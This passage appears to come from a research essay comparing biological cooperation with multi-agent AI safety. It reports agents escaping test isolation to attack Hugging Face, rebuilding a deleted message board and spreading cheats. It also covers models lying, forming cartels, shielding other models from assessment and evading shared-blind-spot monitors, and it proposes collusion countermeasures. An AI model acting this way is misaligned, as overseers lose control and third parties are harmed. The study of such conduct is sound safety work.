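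*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this selection as a repeated game between users and developers. Suppose a developer earns 4 in each round that a user adopts its system, minus a cost of 1 if the system is safe or a penalty of 0.5 if it is unsafe. If users never check, a safe developer earns 3 per round and an unsafe one 3.5. If users check every time and leave after one bad result, the unsafe developer earns 3.5 only once, an average of 0.35 over ten rounds.

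Checking therefore makes safety worthwhile even when the penalty is small. But once nearly all systems are safe, users who don't check do better than those who check, because they save the effort, so checking declines. Bashir and colleagues found that safe, widely used systems lasted when the penalty exceeded the extra cost of safety and checking took little enough effort that users could still do it at least occasionally.

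*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) argues that helpful AI systems gain no advantage over competing lines of AI if the wealth they create is a public good that every line shares. For helpful lines to gain an advantage, people have to direct rewards to the particular systems that help them, as a plant feeds the root nodules that supply it with nitrogen. The paper warns that this will become harder as people lose control over which AI systems get copied.

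### Copies of one model

Groups of agents often run on the same model, so they resemble the clonal cells of a body. An incident in July 2026 showed how closely such agents can cooperate. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in environments it had meant to isolate from one another. Each agent had to exploit a planted flaw and submit a secret code as proof. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

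In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), based mainly on their report, puts the number of agents in the attack at 688 and the number of messages and files exchanged at more than 70,000. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, an internal prototype was responsible for most of the activity, but agents running on another model also took part.

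AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports that some agents recruited others to end their own runs to gather information for the group. This looks like the sacrifice of a slime mould's stalk cells, but stalk cells help related cells reproduce by dying. An agent that ends its run doesn't cause anyone to make more copies of its model.

Training offers a more direct explanation. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI had trained models to work under the direction of other agents, and that OpenAI believes this taught them to defer. Something like kin selection could still occur if developers chose models by the results of whole teams, because this would favour models whose copies helped one another.

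Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If each of five monitors misses 10% of cheats and their errors are independent, all five will miss the same cheat only once in 100,000 cases. But if they share blind spots that cover 8% of cheats, together they will still miss about 8%. The immune system reduces this problem by combining T cells with natural killer cells.

Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family. He expects that when one copy misbehaves, others in the same situation are likely to follow. A safety test designed only to find an agent with a lasting hidden goal could miss this danger. But copies of the same model can still behave differently. In the DeepMind swarm, some copies exploited the flaw in the proof checker while others objected to it.

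### How fast cheating spreads

A mutation that makes a cell cheat normally passes only to the cell's descendants, while an agent can copy a method from any agent whose messages it reads. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the Hugging Face investigation, says that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, notes that official reports don't suggest that the agents made copies of themselves. Ideas spread between them instead, and he compares these ideas to memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for units of culture that people copy from one another. This kind of spread is more like plasmids passing between bacteria than mutations in a body.

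When cheating spreads this way, removing the cheats may not stop it. Killing a mutant cell also removes its mutation, but shutting down an agent leaves its method in the messages that other agents have read. Deleting the messages may not stop it either. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and that the agents eventually rebuilt it.

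The agents still had the same incentive to cheat. Qubit reports that 30 to 40% of the test tasks were faulty, and that some were impossible to complete as intended. Training had rewarded the agents only for obtaining the secret code and had taught them never to give up. OpenAI could have used structural suppression, either by repairing the tasks or by rewarding agents for correctly reporting that a task was impossible.

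Designers can make such changes for all agents at once, whereas a defensive mutation has to spread through a population. They can also change the training. Anderson describes how Claude models lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of a later model, the behaviour disappeared. But designers have to notice the problem and act on it. OpenAI's security system raised an alarm on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, but according to Qubit the engineers on duty let the runs continue.

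### When cooperation is the problem

Cells in a body usually cooperate in ways that serve it, because their genes can reach the next generation only if the body reproduces. Agents don't depend on the people they work for in this way, so their cooperation can harm those people. The closest biological case is tumour cells that help one another spread. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries and divided up the work. Stronger sanctions against agents that failed to help the group would have made the attack more effective.

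The most serious limit of the comparison is that most biological mechanisms protect cooperation within an alliance. Anderson argues that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe group. In one case he describes, safeguards that assessed Claude agents separately failed to stop a hacking group using many of them. In another, the UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs.

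Agents may also monitor one another unreliably. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the Hugging Face attack, although at least one judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. He suggests that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports experiments in which models sometimes protected other models they had been asked to assess.

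Human institutions have more experience with unwanted cooperation, such as companies fixing prices at their customers' expense. Idowu and colleagues call this collusion. They group the measures against it into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose versions of each for AI agents.

Leniency for the first agent to confess makes collusion unstable. Suppose two agents each gain 4 by colluding and face a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of 10. If both stay silent, each expects 4 − 2 = 2. If one confesses first, it keeps its gain and escapes the penalty, so it ends up with 4, while its partner ends up with 4 − 10 = −6. Each agent therefore does better to confess before the other does.

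Idowu and colleagues also explain why such measures may work less well on AI agents than on companies. An agent may have learned to collude without representing what it does as collusion, so it would have nothing to confess. Developers can easily copy or alter an agent, so it is unclear whether a penalty or bad record should carry over to the new version. Copies of one model may choose the same price because they reason alike, so a monitor that treats matching behaviour as evidence of an agreement will raise false alarms. Using a mixture of models would reduce this similarity, and Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more varied algorithms led to less collusion among LLM agents.

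Chassang asks whether agents could police one another on behalf of people. In his game, agents grow barley or hops and must trade with each other to make beer. They can send the beer to humans or use it to acquire more farms. Each agent follows a short written constitution, which others can read before they trade. Suppose helpful agents send half their beer to humans and selfish ones send none. If everyone trades, selfish agents expand twice as fast.

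Now suppose that helpful agents trade only with one another. If they make up a proportion *p* of the population, a helpful agent finds a willing partner with probability *p* and invests half its beer, so it expands at a rate of *p*/2. A selfish agent can trade only with other selfish agents, so it expands at a rate of 1 − *p*. Helpful agents grow faster only when

*p*/2 > 1 − *p*,

or when they make up more than two-thirds of the population. Below that level, refusing to trade with selfish agents can speed up their own decline.

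Chassang's simulations with LLM agents showed a similar weakness. Strict enforcers kept humans supplied with beer for longer than agents that simply shared, but the supply collapsed once enough selfish agents appeared. "Pragmatic" enforcers, which share and exclude others only when they form a large enough majority, kept more sharing going for longer, but they don't share with humans when they lack that majority.

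In most biological models, groups that enforce cooperation grow faster, which can make up for what enforcers lose within the group. In the game, by contrast, sharing with humans slows the growth of the whole helpful group. Agents can also read one another's constitutions accurately, so selfish agents can't pass as helpful ones.

### Predictions and tests

Each comparison suggests a prediction that researchers could test in small, isolated simulations.

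| Comparison | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Meiotic drive and circuits that resist training | Some circuits persist although the network would do better without them | Remove a circuit, retrain the network and compare its errors with those of an untouched network given the same extra training |
| Policing and mutual reporting, from Burgess | Reporting becomes less fair as groups become more complex | Plant known cheats in groups of different sizes and count misses and false alarms |
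| Mimicry and alignment tests, from Eicher | Harmful traits that score well build up when the test stays the same | Select several generations of small models by one test and measure harm with another |
| Clones and copies of one model | Monitors that share a model miss the same cheats | Compare monitors that share a model with a mixed group |
| Plasmids and shared methods | Cheating returns after cheats are removed if their messages or incentives remain | Remove the agents, the messages or the incentive in separate runs |
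| Tumour cells and collusion | Rewarding team success increases cooperation even when it harms users | Train agents on team or individual rewards, then give them tasks in which helping the team harms the user |

The models compared as monitors would need to be equally accurate when working alone. Otherwise a mixed group might do better only because it included a better monitor.
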